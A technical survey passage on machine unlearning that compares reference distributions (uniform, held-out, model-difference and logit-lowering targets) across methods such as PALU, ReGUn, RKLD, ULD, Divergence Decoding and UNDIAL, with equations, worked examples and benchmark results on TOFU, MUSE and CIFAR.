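Improving the teacher had a larger effect than switching from reverse to forward KL. With reverse KL on Llama, briefly fine-tuning the teacher to keep refusing throughout its answer reduced overlap from 0.74 to 0.003. It also raised model utility, TOFU's measure of the knowledge that should remain, from 0.63 to 0.69. Switching to forward KL without fine-tuning the teacher left utility at 0.63.

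## Uniform and held-out references

One way to construct a reference for the forget set is to work out what a model would predict for an example it knew nothing about. Some researchers use the uniform distribution, in which every output is equally likely. Others expect the model to treat the example like any other data outside its training set, so they use the original model's predictions on such data as the reference.

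The idea of training toward ignorance goes back to *Can Bad Teaching Induce Forgetting?*, in which Vikram Chundawat and colleagues introduced a method for image classifiers in 2022. The student copies an "incompetent teacher" (a network with random, untrained weights) on the forget set and the original model on the retain set. An untrained network's predictions are unrelated to what the image shows and are usually spread fairly evenly across the classes.

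### Maximising entropy

With $C$ possible outputs, the uniform distribution $u$ gives each a probability of $1/C$. The reverse KL to it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,u) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{1/C} = \log C + \sum_i p_i \log p_i = \log C - H(p)$$

Since $\log C$ is a constant, matching the uniform distribution in this direction means maximising the entropy of the model's predictions. The loss is zero when the prediction is uniform and $\log C$ when the model is certain of one output.

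For an image classifier with 10 classes, the maximum entropy is 2.30 nats and the uniform target gives each class 10%, which is a reasonable way to express doubt about an image. For a language model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the maximum is 11.76 nats and the target gives each token about 0.0008%. A model that matches this target will almost never reveal a secret, but its text will be gibberish, because even if 100 tokens could sensibly continue a sentence, their combined probability is below 0.1%.

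Like reverse KL, the entropy loss gives a weak gradient on memorised text. Its gradient on the logit of token $j$ is $p_j[\log p_j + H(p)]$. If the secret has a probability of 0.98 and one alternative has the remaining 0.02, the gradient on the secret is only 0.08, compared with 0.98 for forward KL to the same target.

*A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024), an early study of this target for language models, proposes maximising entropy at every next-token prediction on the forget set. It questions the usual ideal of matching a retrained model, because retraining a large language model is impractical and the retrained model's behaviour on the forgotten material is hard to predict. The retrained model may well hallucinate an answer, whereas the paper argues that an unlearned model should show ignorance. By contrast, NPO+ENT, which *Leak@k* (2025) describes, adds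 a term to NPO that minimises entropy on the forget set, so that the model concentrates on fewer outputs and is less likely to generate an undesired one.

### Flattening logits

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so a model whose logits are all equal predicts the uniform distribution. Entesari, Hatami and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Entropic Unlearning*, use this in a method known as PDU. Their forget loss acts on the logits directly, without the softmax, and drives them toward equality. They chose it to avoid the vanishing gradients of entropy-based losses. (The formula they give for entropy maximisation is cross-entropy against a uniform target, which is forward KL plus a constant. It has the same minimum as the entropy loss but different gradients.)

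PDU also replaces the fixed weight on the retain loss. The retain loss is already low when unlearning starts, so Entesari and colleagues see no reason to lower it further. They minimise the forget loss subject to a limit on the retain loss:

$$L_{\text{retain}} \le \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon = (1+\alpha)\, L_{\text{retain}}^{\text{orig}}$$

where $L_{\text{retain}}^{\text{orig}}$ is the original model's loss and $\alpha$ is the fraction of damage the developer will accept. After a warm-up with a fixed weight $\lambda$, training alternates between a gradient step on the model and an update of the weight:

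$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda + \eta_\lambda (L_{\text{retain}} - \varepsilon)\right)$$

The weight on the retain loss grows while that loss is above its limit and shrinks while it is below, so forgetting takes priority only when the retain loss can rise without exceeding the limit.

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters*, keep the flat target but apply it to far fewer logits. Their method, PALU, restricts the target in two ways. The first limits which positions are flattened. A language model such as GPT-4 marks the spans of each answer that contain sensitive information, and the flattening loss applies only to the first three tokens of each span. The rest of the span gets no loss, because a model that fails to begin a name is unlikely to finish it. On ordinary words, a forward KL term keeps the model close to the original distribution.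 Only about a quarter of the tokens in TOFU's forget sets are sensitive, so flattening every position would mostly damage ordinary grammar.

The second restriction is on the vocabulary. At each chosen position, PALU takes the 5,000 tokens with the highest logits in the original model and pulls their logits toward a common value $c$:

$$L = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i \in \text{top } K} (z_i - c)^2$$

Paraphrases of the secret are nearly always among these tokens, so the loss lowers their probability along with the secret's. Zhai and colleagues contrast this with gradient ascent, which they say leaves the probability ratios among the other tokens unchanged. This understates the problem, because gradient ascent widens the second most likely token's lead over the rest.

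On the 5% split of TOFU, Zhai and colleagues obtained these scores:

| Method | Llama 2 7B: forget quality | Utility | Fluency | Llama 3.1 8B: forget quality | Utility | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 1.000 | 0.627 | 0.889 | 1.000 | 0.632 | 0.886 |
| NPO | 0.628 | 0.592 | 0.812 | 0.628 | 0.601 | 0.853 |
| PDU | 0.002 | 0.511 | 0.483 | 0.523 | 0.571 | 0.811 |
| PALU | 0.713 | 0.624 | 0.812 | 0.924 | 0.616 | 0.866 |

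PALU and NPO both score far above the 0.05 threshold for forget quality, so PALU's higher score is weak evidence of better forgetting. Its gain in utility is more informative, since PALU comes within 0.02 of the retrained model on both.

PDU did much worse in this comparison than in its own paper, which reports that it matches or beats the best earlier methods. On the Harry Potter portion of MUSE, it cut knowledge of the retain set from 0.69 to 0.07, which is the damage its constraint is meant to prevent. PALU kept 0.62 and reduced factual recall on the forget set to 0.29, close to the retrained model's 0.30. A competitor ran PDU for this comparison, so tuning may explain part of the gap.

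The ablations mostly support the two restrictions. With Llama 2 7B, flattening three random tokens gave a forget quality of 0.11, flattening every token gave 0.63, and flattening the first three of each span gave 0.71. With the 13B model, flattening every token did slightly better than flattening three (0.58 against 0.50). Restricting the loss to the single most likely token reduced utility almost to zero, and the benefit of adding more tokens levelled off at around 5,000. Zhai and colleagues attribute the collapse to probability shifting to synonyms, which would explain poor forgetting but not obviously the lost utility.

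They also tried four values of $c$. A strictly uniform target disrupted the model too much, and the mean of all the model's current logits worked best. If the 5,000 flattened logits all equal the overall mean, the remaining logits must average to the same value. Because the exponential function is convex, the flattened tokens can then hold at most $K/V$ of the total probability, where $V$ is the vocabulary size. For Llama 3.1 that is about 4%. A model that reached this target would choose a token from outside its original top 5,000 at least 96% of the time, and its answers would turn to nonsense at every sensitive word. PALU's fluency scores suggest that training moves the model toward the target but stops well before reaching it, and the good results depend on this.

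### The trace left by a flat prediction

A retrained model has learned from similar data, so its predictions are informed rather than flat, and an image classifier's are usually right. Training toward a uniform target can reveal which examples someone asked to remove, because the model then has unusually low confidence on them. Lee and colleagues warned of the same problem with unusually improbable text.

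Researchers test for this with membership inference attacks, which try to determine from a model's outputs whether an example was in its training data. They often report the AUC, the chance that the attack rates a random forget-set example as more likely to be training data than a random example the model never saw. An AUC of 0.5 means the attack does no better than chance. An AUC far below 0.5 reveals as much as one equally far above it, because the attacker can reverse the attack's predictions.

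With Llama 3.1 on TOFU, PALU's AUC under a loss-based attack was 0.14, compared with 0.36 for the retrained model. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that PALU favours strong suppression over matching the retrained model. Methods without flat targets can also score low. On Llama 2, NPO scored 0.17, about the same as PALU's 0.18. PDU, which flattens the distribution over the whole vocabulary, came closer to the retrained model on Llama 3.1, at 0.44. But under a second attack, Min-K%++, PDU scored 0.91 and the retrained model 0.49. Min-K%++ compares each token's probability with the model's full distribution at that position, so PDU could score high if its distribution is much flatter but the true token still stands slightly above the rest.

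How much it matters if unlearning leaves a trace depends on why someone wants the data removed. If a person asked a company to erase their records, it is a privacy failure if an outsider can tell that the model once had them. The same trace hardly matters when the removed data is instructions for making a weapon.

### Predictions on unseen data

Mirlach, Laguna and Vogt (2026), in *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning*, argue that forgotten examples should look like unseen ones, and they build their reference from images that the model never trained on. Their method, ReGUn, needs a labelled held-out set from the same source as the training data. Each training step goes as follows:

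1. Take a batch of forget-set images and count how many belong to each class.
2. Draw a batch of held-out images with the same number from each class.
3. Run the frozen original model on the held-out images and average its predictions into one distribution $q$.
4. Compute the forward KL from $q$ to the current model's prediction on each forget-set image, add the ordinary training loss on a batch of retain-set images, and update the model.

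The original model was trained on the forget set, but this procedure never runs it on forget-set images. The procedure adds one forward pass per step, or none if the held-out predictions are computed in advance.

Mirlach and colleagues tested ReGUn on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, which have 10, 100 and 200 classes of small images. They removed a random 1%, 10% or 50% of the training pool and compared ReGUn with nine other methods, including gradient ascent, further training on the retain set alone, and the incompetent teacher. Their summary score is the average gap from the retrained model, in percentage points, across accuracy on the retain, forget and test sets and the AUC of a membership attack. The attack compares the model's probability for the true class with the probabilities from four models trained without the forget set.

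On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, ReGUn had the smallest gap at 1% and 50% forgetting (1.21 and 1.48). At 10% it came second with 2.00, behind AMUN (1.46), which trains on adversarially altered images. The original model's gap was only 3.9 to 4.8, so this benchmark leaves little room for improvement. The differences were larger on Tiny-ImageNet with Swin-T, a vision transformer. ReGUn's gap there was 3.05 at 10%, compared with 5.93 for the next best method, and 1.37 at 50%, compared with 3.32. At 1%, SalUn, which trains selected weights on random labels, had the smallest gap, 3.73 to ReGUn's 5.82. ReGUn also reduced general accuracy, scoring 52.7% on the Tiny-ImageNet test set at 10% forgetting, compared with 59.3% for the retrained model.

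The comparison with the incompetent teacher bears most directly on the trace. These are the Tiny-ImageNet results with Swin-T, in percent:

| Model | Forget accuracy / attack AUC at 1% | At 10% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100.0 / 87.8 | 100.0 / 86.4 | 100.0 / 79.7 |
| Retrained | 61.5 / 49.8 | 59.5 / 50.3 | 48.3 / 50.3 |
| Incompetent teacher | 63.7 / 25.0 | 61.1 / 28.2 | 60.6 / 38.5 |
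| ReGUn | 52.9 / 45.1 | 63.3 / 49.9 | 48.2 / 47.9 |

With forget sets of 1% and 10%, the model trained on the incompetent teacher classifies forgotten images about as accurately as the retrained model does, so measuring accuracy alone wouldn't reveal a problem. But its confidence in the right class is so low that an attacker who reverses the attack's predictions gets an AUC of 75% at 1%. ReGUn's AUC is much closer to 50%, though a simpler attack based only on the loss still gave 40.5% at 1%. The incompetent teacher doesn't always leave such a trace, since its AUC on CIFAR-10 was within two points of 50% at every forget-set size.

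The held-out reference may not explain ReGUn's advantage, because with balanced classes it is close to uniform on average. Mirlach and colleagues stress that their target is not a uniform distribution, which is true of any single batch. But a batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images has about 13 from each class, and averaging confident predictions spread evenly over ten classes gives a nearly uniform distribution. For any forgotten image, the target probability of its own class averages about 11%. A retrained model classifies about 94% of the forgotten images correctly, so its typical prediction for one of them is very different from this target. ReGUn's forget accuracy on CIFAR-10 stays above 93% probably because the retain loss still trains the model to recognise other images of the same classes.

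Their ablations fit this explanation. Drawing the held-out images at random, without matching classes, changed the gap only slightly in most settings. Using the retrained model to produce $q$ also made little difference, although the method tries to imitate that model. Mirlach and colleagues attribute this to averaging, which left only 2.6% to 11.5% of the disagreement between the original and retrained models on held-out images. They conclude that the original model is an adequate teacher when the forget set is random. But averaging also removes the information about individual images.

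The exception is forgetting an entire class, where the retrained model was the better teacher. Every image in the forget batch then has the same label, so the average is no longer flat, and the original model's predictions put most of the probability on the class it should forget.

### Uniform against held-out

None of Mirlach and colleagues' baselines trains toward a uniform distribution, so their results can't separate the effect of the reference from that of the rest of the method. Khosrowshahli, Asobiela and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Reference-Aligned Machine Unlearning*, compare the two references within one method, RAUL, on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. They use reverse KL, and their held-out reference is the current model's average prediction over a set of unseen images. They combine the forget and retain losses either with a fixed weight or with UPGrad, which adjusts the two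 gradients so that a step to improve one loss doesn't worsen the other. The average gaps from the retrained model were:

| Reference | 10% forgotten, fixed weight | 10%, UPGrad | 50% forgotten, fixed weight | 50%, UPGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 3.24 | 2.53 | 10.70 | 6.75 |
| Held-out | 2.72 | 2.23 | 9.52 | 9.22 |

The held-out reference was closer in three of the four comparisons, and the uniform reference was clearly closer in the fourth. Khosrowshahli and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off in which a model trained toward the uniform reference forgets more and one trained toward the held-out reference retains more.

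The uniform reference's win is doubtful because the retrained model used as the benchmark had a test accuracy of only 79.7%. Mirlach and colleagues' model, also retrained without half of its CIFAR-10 data, reached 90.3%. With such a low benchmark, losing accuracy counts as getting closer to the ideal. With UPGrad at 50%, the uniform reference left the model at 84.8% test accuracy and the held-out reference left it at 92.1%, so the held-out reference would have come out ahead on this measure against a benchmark of 90.3%. The reported means also appear to average over a range of learning rates, including poor ones.

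The held-out reference had no clear advantage over the uniform one on the membership attack. With UPGrad, the uniform reference was closer to the retrained model at both forget-set sizes (2.8 points away versus 4.0, and 4.3 versus 5.8). With a fixed weight, the two were level at 10%, and the held-out reference was closer at 50%. If the unseen images are spread evenly over CIFAR-10's ten classes, their average prediction is close to 10% for each class, so the two references are nearly identical. The differences in results may then come mostly from the training procedure, since only the held-out reference changes as the model does.

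The held-out references tested here don't fully resolve the concern about flat predictions. ReGUn leaves a much weaker trace than the incompetent teacher on the harder datasets, but its target is also nearly flat on CIFAR-10, so the weaker trace may come as much from the balance with the retain loss as from the reference. A reference has to depend on the individual example to reproduce a retrained model's confidence.

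That requirement is stricter for text. ReGUn and RAUL are methods for image classifiers, and both papers leave language models to future work. Averaging a language model's next-token predictions over unseen documents would give roughly the overall frequency of each word, which is a poor prediction for almost any sentence. A usable reference for a language model has to come from a prediction in the same context as the forgotten token.

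## References from the difference between two models

The original model already makes a prediction in the same context as the forgotten token, and most of that prediction is worth keeping. For example, it knows that a place should follow "was born in". Only the part that comes from the forget set has to go. Several methods look for that part by comparing two models, one of which knows the forget set better than the other. If the better-informed model gives a token a higher logit, the token probably carries some of the knowledge to be removed. Subtracting the difference from the original model's logits gives a reference:

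$$z^{\text{ref}} = z^{\text{orig}} - \alpha\,(z^{+} - z^{-}), \qquad q_i \propto p_i^{\text{orig}} \left(\frac{p_i^{-}}{p_i^{+}}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The plus sign marks the model that knows the forget set better, the minus sign marks the one that knows it less well, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the subtraction. If the two models were the original and the retrained model, $\alpha = 1$ would give exactly the retrained model's distribution. In practice, each method uses stand-ins for these two models:

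| Method | Knows the forget set better | Knows it less well |
|---|---|---|
| Who's Harry Potter?, RKLD | the original model, trained further on the forget set | the original model |
| ULD | a small assistant trained on the forget set | the uniform distribution |
| Divergence Decoding | a small model trained on the forget set | a small model trained on the retain set |

(ELM gets its difference from two prompts to one model.)

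### "Who's Harry Potter?"

Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich brought this idea to unlearning in *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), which tried to make Llama 2 forget the Harry Potter books. They trained the model further on the books to get a "reinforced" model, and then computed

$$z^{\text{generic}} = z^{\text{orig}} - \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z^{\text{reinforced}} - z^{\text{orig}})$$

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, so the formula lowers a token's logit only if the extra training raised it.

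This gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, but Eldan and Russinovich took only the top-scoring token at each position as a label and fine-tuned the model on these labels in the ordinary way. (They also replaced names from the books with generic ones.) The target was therefore a one-hot distribution, which discarded the scores of all the other plausible tokens.

A 2024 revision by Yujian Liu and colleagues, *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter*, does train on a full distribution but drops the reinforced model. It replaces the name of the person to be forgotten with several other names, runs the original model on each version, changes the names back in the predictions, and trains the student to match their average.

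### The subtraction on four tokens

Suppose the original probabilities are again (0.80, 0.10, 0.05, 0.05), with the secret first. If the logits are free parameters, further training on the secret raises its logit and lowers the others in proportion to their probabilities. The table uses $\alpha = 8$, the value in RKLD.

| Change in the logits after further training | What is subtracted | Reference |
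|---|---|---|
| +0.5, −0.25, −0.125, −0.125 | the full difference | (0.01, 0.72, 0.13, 0.13) |
| +0.5, −0.25, −0.125, −0.125 | rises only (ReLU) | (0.07, 0.47, 0.23, 0.23) |
| +0.5, +0.25, −0.125, −0.125 | rises only (ReLU) | (0.11, 0.11, 0.39, 0.39) |

Further training moved the logits toward the secret. In the first row, subtracting eight times that change has the same effect on the logits as a large step of gradient ascent, so the runner-up gets most of the freed probability. The ReLU prevents this in the second row, where the three other tokens keep their original proportions.

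In the third row, further training has also raised the second token's logit. If that token is a paraphrase of the secret, lowering it is correct, and the reference does so without anyone having to identify the paraphrase. But the logit may have risen only because the word is common in the forget set's answers. The reference then removes a harmless word, and the secret's probability is 0.11 instead of 0.07 because it receives some of the probability that word would have had.

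The damage can be worse at positions that contain no secret. Suppose the token with a probability of 0.80 is the word "in" after "was born". Because it is part of the forget set's text, further training can raise its logit too. A rise of only 0.2 cuts its probability in the reference from 80% to 45%, and a rise of 0.5 cuts it to 7%, just as if it were the secret. Training barely changes the logits of words that the model already predicts with near certainty, which partly protects those words but gives a thoroughly memorised secret the same protection.

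### RKLD

*RKLD* (Wang, Zi and colleagues, 2024) keeps the Harry Potter formula but trains on the whole distribution. A revised version appeared at the NAACL conference as *Balancing Forget Quality and Model Utility* (2025), with the method renamed RKLU. This section uses RKLD throughout because a different unlearning method from 2026 is also called RKLU.

The procedure first trains a copy of the original model on the forget set for ten more epochs and builds the teacher's logits with the ReLU formula. It then runs the teacher and the student on the forget set and minimises the reverse KL between their output distributions at each token. It does not require a retain set, though Wang and colleagues also tested versions with one.

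The teacher scored low on both forget quality and utility, and Wang and colleagues offer two reasons. The original model had already learned the forget set, so the extra training taught the copy little that carries over to paraphrases, and subtracting logits makes predictions on unrelated text worse. The student does better, probably because it is trained on the teacher's predictions only for the forget set, where the subtraction is most informative.

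Wang and colleagues give two arguments for reverse KL. The first is the usual one, that it pushes hardest against tokens the teacher makes unlikely, which here are the tokens to forget. The second is that it pushes the student less strongly to copy rises in token probability that occur in the teacher only because the softmax redistributes the probability removed from the secret. This second argument holds only if training stops early, since forward and reverse KL have the same minimum. The 2024 preprint misdescribes where forward KL penalises the student, and the published version corrects this.

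They then trained Llama 2 7B with each loss and the same teacher:

| TOFU split | Loss | Forget quality | ROUGE-L | Probability of the forgotten answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | forward KL | 0.479 | 0.30 | 0.084 |
| 1% | reverse KL | 0.966 | 0.25 | 0.064 |
| 5% | forward KL | 0.00003 | 0.33 | 0.174 |
| 5% | reverse KL | 0.793 | 0.31 | 0.029 |
| 10% | forward KL | 0.00000001 | 0.34 | 0.257 |
| 10% | reverse KL | 0.518 | 0.33 | 0.039 |

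(The paper prints the ROUGE-L score for forward KL at 5% as 32.73, which looks like a misplaced decimal point.)

Forward and reverse KL produce outputs whose wording is about equally far from the forgotten answers, but on the two larger splits forward KL leaves those answers six to seven times as probable as reverse KL does. The collapse in forget quality somewhat overstates the difference because forget quality is a p-value, and the 10% split has ten times as many questions as the 1% split, so the test can detect much smaller gaps. The probabilities don't have this problem, and they clearly favour reverse KL.

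This fits the stronger gradients of reverse KL at moderate probabilities. It doesn't contradict Pang and colleagues, who found forward KL better, because their teacher gave a useful signal at only a few positions. RKLD's teacher lowers the secret's probability wherever the extra training raised it, and lowers it steeply with $\alpha = 8$. Wang and colleagues used one learning rate for all their experiments, so forward KL might have done better with a learning rate tuned for it.

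One of their examples shows what the full distribution adds. The original model had learned that the fictitious author Hina Ameen was born in Karachi. They gave each unlearned model the start of a sentence about her birthplace and listed its five most likely continuations. After gradient ascent, these were fragments such as "AG" and "Ames". After training on "I don't know" answers, Karachi still ranked first. Forward KL left Karachi in third place, while reverse KL gave Lahore, Islamabad, Multan, Faisalabad and Abbottabad. The reverse KL model thus no longer gives the correct city but still predicts a Pakistani one, which is roughly what one would expect of a retrained model. When asked directly, it answers that she was born in Lahore, so a developer who would prefer an admission of ignorance needs a different reference.

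RKLD also did little damage to the model's other abilities. After the model was trained to forget 10% of TOFU without a retain set, its average accuracy on general benchmarks was 57.3%, compared with 58.3% for the original model, 55.7% for NPO and 53.6% for gradient ascent. On 400 passages from Harry Potter, RKLD reduced ROUGE-L from 16.3 to 3.9, though there was no retrained model to show how low the score should be. In the same experiment, perplexity on Wikipedia text, which is lower when a model predicts the text better, rose from 11.8 to only 12.6, compared with 21.5 for NPO and 1,014 for gradient ascent.

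### Getting the difference from smaller models

The extra training in RKLD can raise the probability of ordinary words along with secrets, so the difference between the two models mixes knowledge with style. In *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (NeurIPS 2024), Ji, Liu and colleagues try to remove the style through training. Their method, ULD, builds an assistant model from the original model's first few layers (for example, 8 of Llama 2's 32) and its output layer. They freeze these weights and train small added matrices with fewer than 20 million parameters.

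The assistant learns the forget set and paraphrases of it by ordinary training. On the retain set it learns to predict the uniform distribution. ULD then subtracts the assistant's logits from the original model's:

$$z^{\text{ref}} = z^{\text{orig}} - \alpha\, z^{\text{assistant}}$$

When the assistant's prediction is uniform, its logits are all equal, so subtracting them leaves the output distribution unchanged. Using the uniform distribution to preserve predictions is unusual. Ji and colleagues argue that the method also solves a problem with retain sets, which can never cover everything a model should retain. They reason that the assistant has to learn only the forget set and starts with little knowledge of anything else.

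On the 1%, 5% and 10% splits of TOFU, ULD's forget quality was 0.99, 0.73 and 0.52, close to RKLD's scores. Model utility stayed at the original 0.62 on all three splits, while NPO with ordinary retain training lowered it to 0.53 on the 10% split. Ji and colleagues report that ULD loses 0% of utility, but ROUGE-L on the retain set fell from 98.2 to 85.9 on the 10% split. ULD took less than a third as long to train as the most competitive baseline.

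However, ordinary words are not fully protected. The assistant trains on every word of the forget documents, so it learns to predict "in" as well as "Karachi" in those contexts, and the subtraction lowers both. Grammar often makes "in" so probable under the original model that it remains likely after the subtraction, but this depends on $\alpha$.

Merchant and Levy (2026), in *Divergence Decoding*, avoid this by using two small models that both know the grammar:

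$$z^{\text{ref}} = z^{\text{orig}} + \alpha\,(z^{\text{retain}} - z^{\text{forget}})$$

For the news portion of MUSE, Merchant and Levy fine-tuned one 1.3-billion-parameter model on the forget set and another on the retain set. TOFU's retain set is about nine times larger than its forget set, so two models trained this way would differ in much more than their knowledge of the authors in the forget set. For TOFU, they used one model trained on the full dataset and another trained on the retain set alone.

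Suppose that at the secret's position in the four-token example, the small model that knows the secret predicts (0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10) and the other predicts (0.10, 0.30, 0.30, 0.30). With $\alpha = 1.5$, the reference is (0.04, 0.48, 0.24, 0.24). At the position after "was born", both small models would predict "in" with about the same probability, so the logit differences cancel and "in" stays at 80%.

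A second version, Rank DD, finds the $k$ tokens on which the models diverge most and blocks them. Both versions can run at inference time, with the small models correcting each prediction of the large one, and neither changes the large model's weights. Anyone with those weights can skip the correction and recover everything it suppressed, and the same is true of ULD. A correction at inference time is therefore not enough for a company that releases its weights or has to delete the data itself.

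Merchant and Levy handle this by distilling the linear version into the original model. Their loss has the student first, so it is reverse KL, and they train on the forget set alone. These are their results for Llama 3.1 8B on the 10% split of TOFU, with one-billion-parameter auxiliary models:

| Model | Combined score | Memorisation | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
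| Retrained | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 1.03 |
| Divergence Decoding, linear | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Divergence Decoding, Rank DD | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Divergence Decoding, distilled | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| NPO | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Who's Harry Potter? | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.94 |
| ULD | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.42 |

A higher memorisation score means that less of the forget set remains, and the combined score is the harmonic mean of the other three. Rank DD beats the retrained model only because it suppresses the forget set further than retraining does. The linear version imitates the retrained model more closely, with all three scores within 0.03 of that model's. Distillation lowers each score slightly, but the distilled model still beats NPO. The distilled model also leaked about as much as the retrained one on a test that samples many answers to each question.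 ULD's utility is much lower here than in its own paper. Merchant and Levy ran ULD themselves on a different model, so the settings may partly explain the gap.

The results also depend on $\alpha$. The privacy score was 0.53 at $\alpha = 1$, 0.95 at 1.5, and 0.73 at 2. With three-billion-parameter auxiliaries, the best $\alpha$ was 1.2. Larger auxiliaries probably learn more of the forget set, so their difference needs less amplification. Merchant and Levy found these values by trying many and comparing the results with the benchmark's retrained model, which a developer with a real deletion request doesn't have.

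On MUSE, the method was only slightly better than the best baselines at removing factual knowledge, and it was worse at preventing verbatim recall. The method also did much worse on TOFU with auxiliaries from other model families. Its best combined scores with these were 0.59 for OLMo or Gemma and 0.56 for Qwen, below NPO's 0.67, although Merchant and Levy describe them as competitive.

Running two small models with $n$ parameters each beside a large one with $N$ adds about $2n/N$ to the computation, or 20% for a 10-billion-parameter model with one-billion-parameter auxiliaries. The delay is usually below 0.1% if the small models run in parallel on separate processors. Distillation removes the running cost but requires training the large model. For $e$ epochs on a forget set of $d$ tokens, Merchant and Levy calculate that it pays off once the model has processed

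$$\left(\frac{3N}{2n} + 1\right) e\, d$$

tokens in use. For an 8-billion-parameter model, one-billion-parameter auxiliaries and ten epochs, this is 130 times the length of the forget set. A widely used chatbot would pass that quickly, but a one-off analysis might never reach it.

### What a stand-in can guarantee

Dine and Furon (2026), in *Behavioral Guarantees for Proxy Based Unlearning*, study when this kind of subtraction brings a model closer to the ideal, and how to choose $\alpha$ without a retrained model. Let $r$ be the true distribution of the retained data, which a perfect retrained model would learn. Substituting the formula for the reference into the KL divergence gives an exact identity, with every term averaged over contexts:

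$$\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,q) = \mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p^{\text{orig}}) + Z(\alpha) + \alpha\left[\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p^{-}) - \mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p^{+})\right]$$

$$Z(\alpha) = \log \sum_i p_i^{\text{orig}} \left(\frac{p_i^{-}}{p_i^{+}}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The first term is the original model's distance from the ideal, so unlearning helps if the sum of the other two terms is negative. The bracket is negative if the stand-in with less knowledge of the forget set is closer to the ideal than the other stand-in. $Z$ is convex and equals zero at $\alpha = 0$. If the stand-in with more knowledge of the forget set also imitates the original model better, $Z$ first falls and then rises, crossing zero again at some value $\alpha_{\max}$. This gives Dine and Furon's first result, that if the bracket is negative, then for any $\alpha$ up to $\alpha_{\max}$ the reference is at least as close to the ideal as the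 original model was.

A developer can find $\alpha_{\max}$ with a simple numerical search, since $Z$ involves only models the developer already has. For the two small models in the four-token example, $\alpha_{\max}$ is about 1.42. A real calculation would average over many contexts instead of using one.

The second result bounds the remaining distance in terms of the errors of the two stand-ins. These errors have opposite signs in the bound, so they largely cancel if both stand-ins are wrong to a similar degree. This is a reason to prefer two small models of the same design, as in Divergence Decoding, over a trained model paired with something much cruder.

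Dine and Furon show that ULD also fits their framework, with the uniform distribution as the less informed stand-in, but it is less clear whether ULD meets their condition. On retain text, the assistant is nearly uniform, so the bracket is close to zero and the forget documents determine its sign. The assistant predicts ordinary words in the forget documents well, while a uniform distribution over Llama 2's 32,000 tokens is about 10 nats away from a confident correct prediction. Ordinary words make up most of the text, so the condition may well fail. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so ULD can still work without this guarantee.

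Dine and Furon tested their method on image classifiers. In one experiment, they used it to make a classifier that separates vehicles from animals forget the airplane images in its training data. The stand-ins were Gaussian models of image features. Fitting them took less than 5% of the time needed for retraining. The best of them reduced the divergence from the retrained model on the forgotten images from 5.0 nats to 0.48, while SalUn, given somewhat more time, increased it to 7.0. However, in an audit of individual images, only 59% of the forgotten images got predictions that were more like the retrained model's than the original's.

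In another experiment, they compared $\alpha_{\max}$ with a fixed $\alpha$ of 1. With accurate stand-ins, the choice made almost no difference to the divergence (0.14 nats against 0.13). With deliberately inaccurate stand-ins, $\alpha_{\max}$ was 2.38 and reduced the divergence to 0.33 nats, while $\alpha = 1$ left it at 2.69.

The mathematics still applies to language models if each token is treated as a class and the preceding text as the input, but these experiments don't test the framework on language models. The guarantee is also an average over contexts, so a reference can satisfy it and still leave intact the address of the person who requested deletion. The condition on the stand-ins failed in a substantial number of runs when the stand-ins or the image features were poor. Dine and Furon therefore check the condition on held-out retained data and cancel the unlearning if it fails.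 They can't check it on the forget set without knowing what an ideal model would predict there.

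## References from lowering one logit

A reference built from the difference between two models requires at least one extra model, which has usually memorised the data someone wants deleted. In *UNDIAL*, Dong, Lin and colleagues (2025) warn that this extra model is itself a risk if anyone else obtains it. They build the reference from the original model alone. At each position in the forget set, they lower the logit of the token that actually came next and leave the others unchanged.

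If the true token $k$ has probability $p_k$ and its logit falls by $\gamma$, the reference is

$$q_k = \frac{p_k e^{-\gamma}}{1 - p_k + p_k e^{-\gamma}}, \qquad q_j = \frac{p_j}{1 - p_k + p_k e^{-\gamma}} \quad \text{for } j \neq k$$

All the other probabilities grow by the same factor, so the ratios among them don't change, whereas gradient ascent widens the runner-up's lead.

Three later methods use the same idea. The table shows the reference that each builds from the probabilities (0.80, 0.10, 0.05, 0.05), with the secret first:

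| Method | Edit to the true token | Reference | Positions edited | Model edited | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNDIAL | logit falls by a fixed $\gamma$ (here 3) | (0.17, 0.42, 0.21, 0.21) | all | original | forward KL |
| Unilogit | probability set to $1/V$ | (0.00, 0.50, 0.25, 0.25) | all | current | reverse KL |
| PROD | probability set to 0, then a filter on unlikely tokens | (0, 0.50, 0.25, 0.25) | all | original | forward KL |
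| SHRED | probability set to 0 | (0, 0.50, 0.25, 0.25) | the half where the true token is least likely | original | forward KL |

(UNDIAL and PROD use cross-entropy, which differs from forward KL only by a constant when the reference is fixed.)

### How far to lower it

UNDIAL's subtraction divides the token's odds by $e^\gamma$, which is about 20 for $\gamma = 3$. A token with probability 0.80 has odds of 4 to 1, which fall to about 0.2 to 1, or a probability of 0.17.

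The same subtraction lowers a token's probability much less when that probability is close to 1. With $\gamma = 3$, a probability of 0.98 falls only to 0.71 and one of 0.997 to 0.94, so a model that matched the reference would still output a well-memorised secret. With $\gamma = 10$, the token at 0.80 falls to 0.0002 and the one at 0.98 to 0.002.

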